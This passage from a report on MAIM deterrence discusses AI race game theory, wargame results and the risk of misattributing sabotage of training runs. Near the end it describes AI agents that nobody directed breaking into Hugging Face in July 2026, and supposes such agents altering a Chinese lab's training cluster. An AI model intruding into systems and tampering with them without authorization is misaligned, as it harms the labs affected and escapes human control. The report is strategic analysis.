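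Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work as predicted. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. These are his personal estimates, and he notes that China's decision would depend partly on how it expected the United States to respond.

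### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), published three months before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, Katzke and Futerman describe why spying might leave the leader in an AI race without a good option. They accept two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they may keep pace, and the leader gains little by racing, but if they cannot, they may attack before the leader finishes.

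The leader could avoid sabotage if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might choose not to sabotage it because they still expected to win, but that would require a race so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

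Spying on training metrics could make this dilemma worse. If Chinese spies could read the test scores of an American training run but copy nothing else, Beijing would get a warning without the means to match the American model. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, an attack would be especially tempting in that case. A laboratory that protects its weights well but leaves its training dashboards exposed could create this situation.

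Katzke and Futerman do not think a race is inevitable. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, a state does better by holding back when

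10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 11%. A state would need very little trust. But if winning alone were worth 9, it would need p to be above 50%, and a single false report of a secret project could be enough to break an agreement.

### What happens in games and scenarios

No state is publicly known to have adopted MAIM, so some of the evidence comes from games in which people play the rival governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Some players act as the American and Chinese governments, and others run technology companies trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

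Players very often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets. Late in a game, one alliance frequently led in AI while the other led in hacking, so a theft could quickly change who was winning. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In one typical move, China and the company Tencent learned of an American project through public research or spying, and launched a cyberattack to halt it or steal the technology.

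In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity chose to cheat. Building up military forces seemed to destabilize the games less than building up hacking power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be because players could see a military build-up, whereas teams could often develop hacking power in secret.

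These findings come from the reflections of three facilitators, who mostly describe how often things happened without giving counts. The games' rules also encouraged some of the behavior. For example, teams had a stock of cyber power to use, and the success of secret research often depended on hacking or on stopping hackers. Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a laggard might attack, so the two papers don't independently support that prediction.

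Abecassis saw a more consistent pattern in two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he cautioned that his sample was limited.

In the written AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast from April 2025, the crisis begins when China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The US president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because the Chinese have already cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. The Americans know what China has taken, so the scenario gives little indication of what would happen if one side misread the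 other's training metrics.

### Mistaking an accident for sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, making it hard to tell who was behind an attack. The attackers might even be AI systems that nobody was directing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a dangerous project anyway. That may be true when a government is deciding whether to start one. But they also say early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't understand that warning without knowing who sent it.

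The victim may not know it has been attacked, because broken machines and sudden rises in loss are normal in large training runs, as engineers at Meta and Marin found. If a foreign state had threatened to degrade a company's training, the company's engineers could also easily suspect sabotage when a run went badly.

Suppose that AI agents no state had sent, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, got into a Chinese laboratory's training cluster and changed its settings. Investigators would find American software, American servers and hundreds of agents working together. A deliberate American attack could leave the same traces, so Beijing could not use them to tell whether Washington was responsible. It would have to rely on what it already believed about American intentions, and it would be more likely to assume the attack was deliberate if Washington had publicly threatened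 to sabotage Chinese AI projects.

Washington could deny responsibility, but Beijing would find the denial harder to believe under MAIM, which relies on covert sabotage near the bottom of its escalation ladder. If Beijing retaliated against an American training run, Washington would consider the attack unprovoked and might respond more severely.
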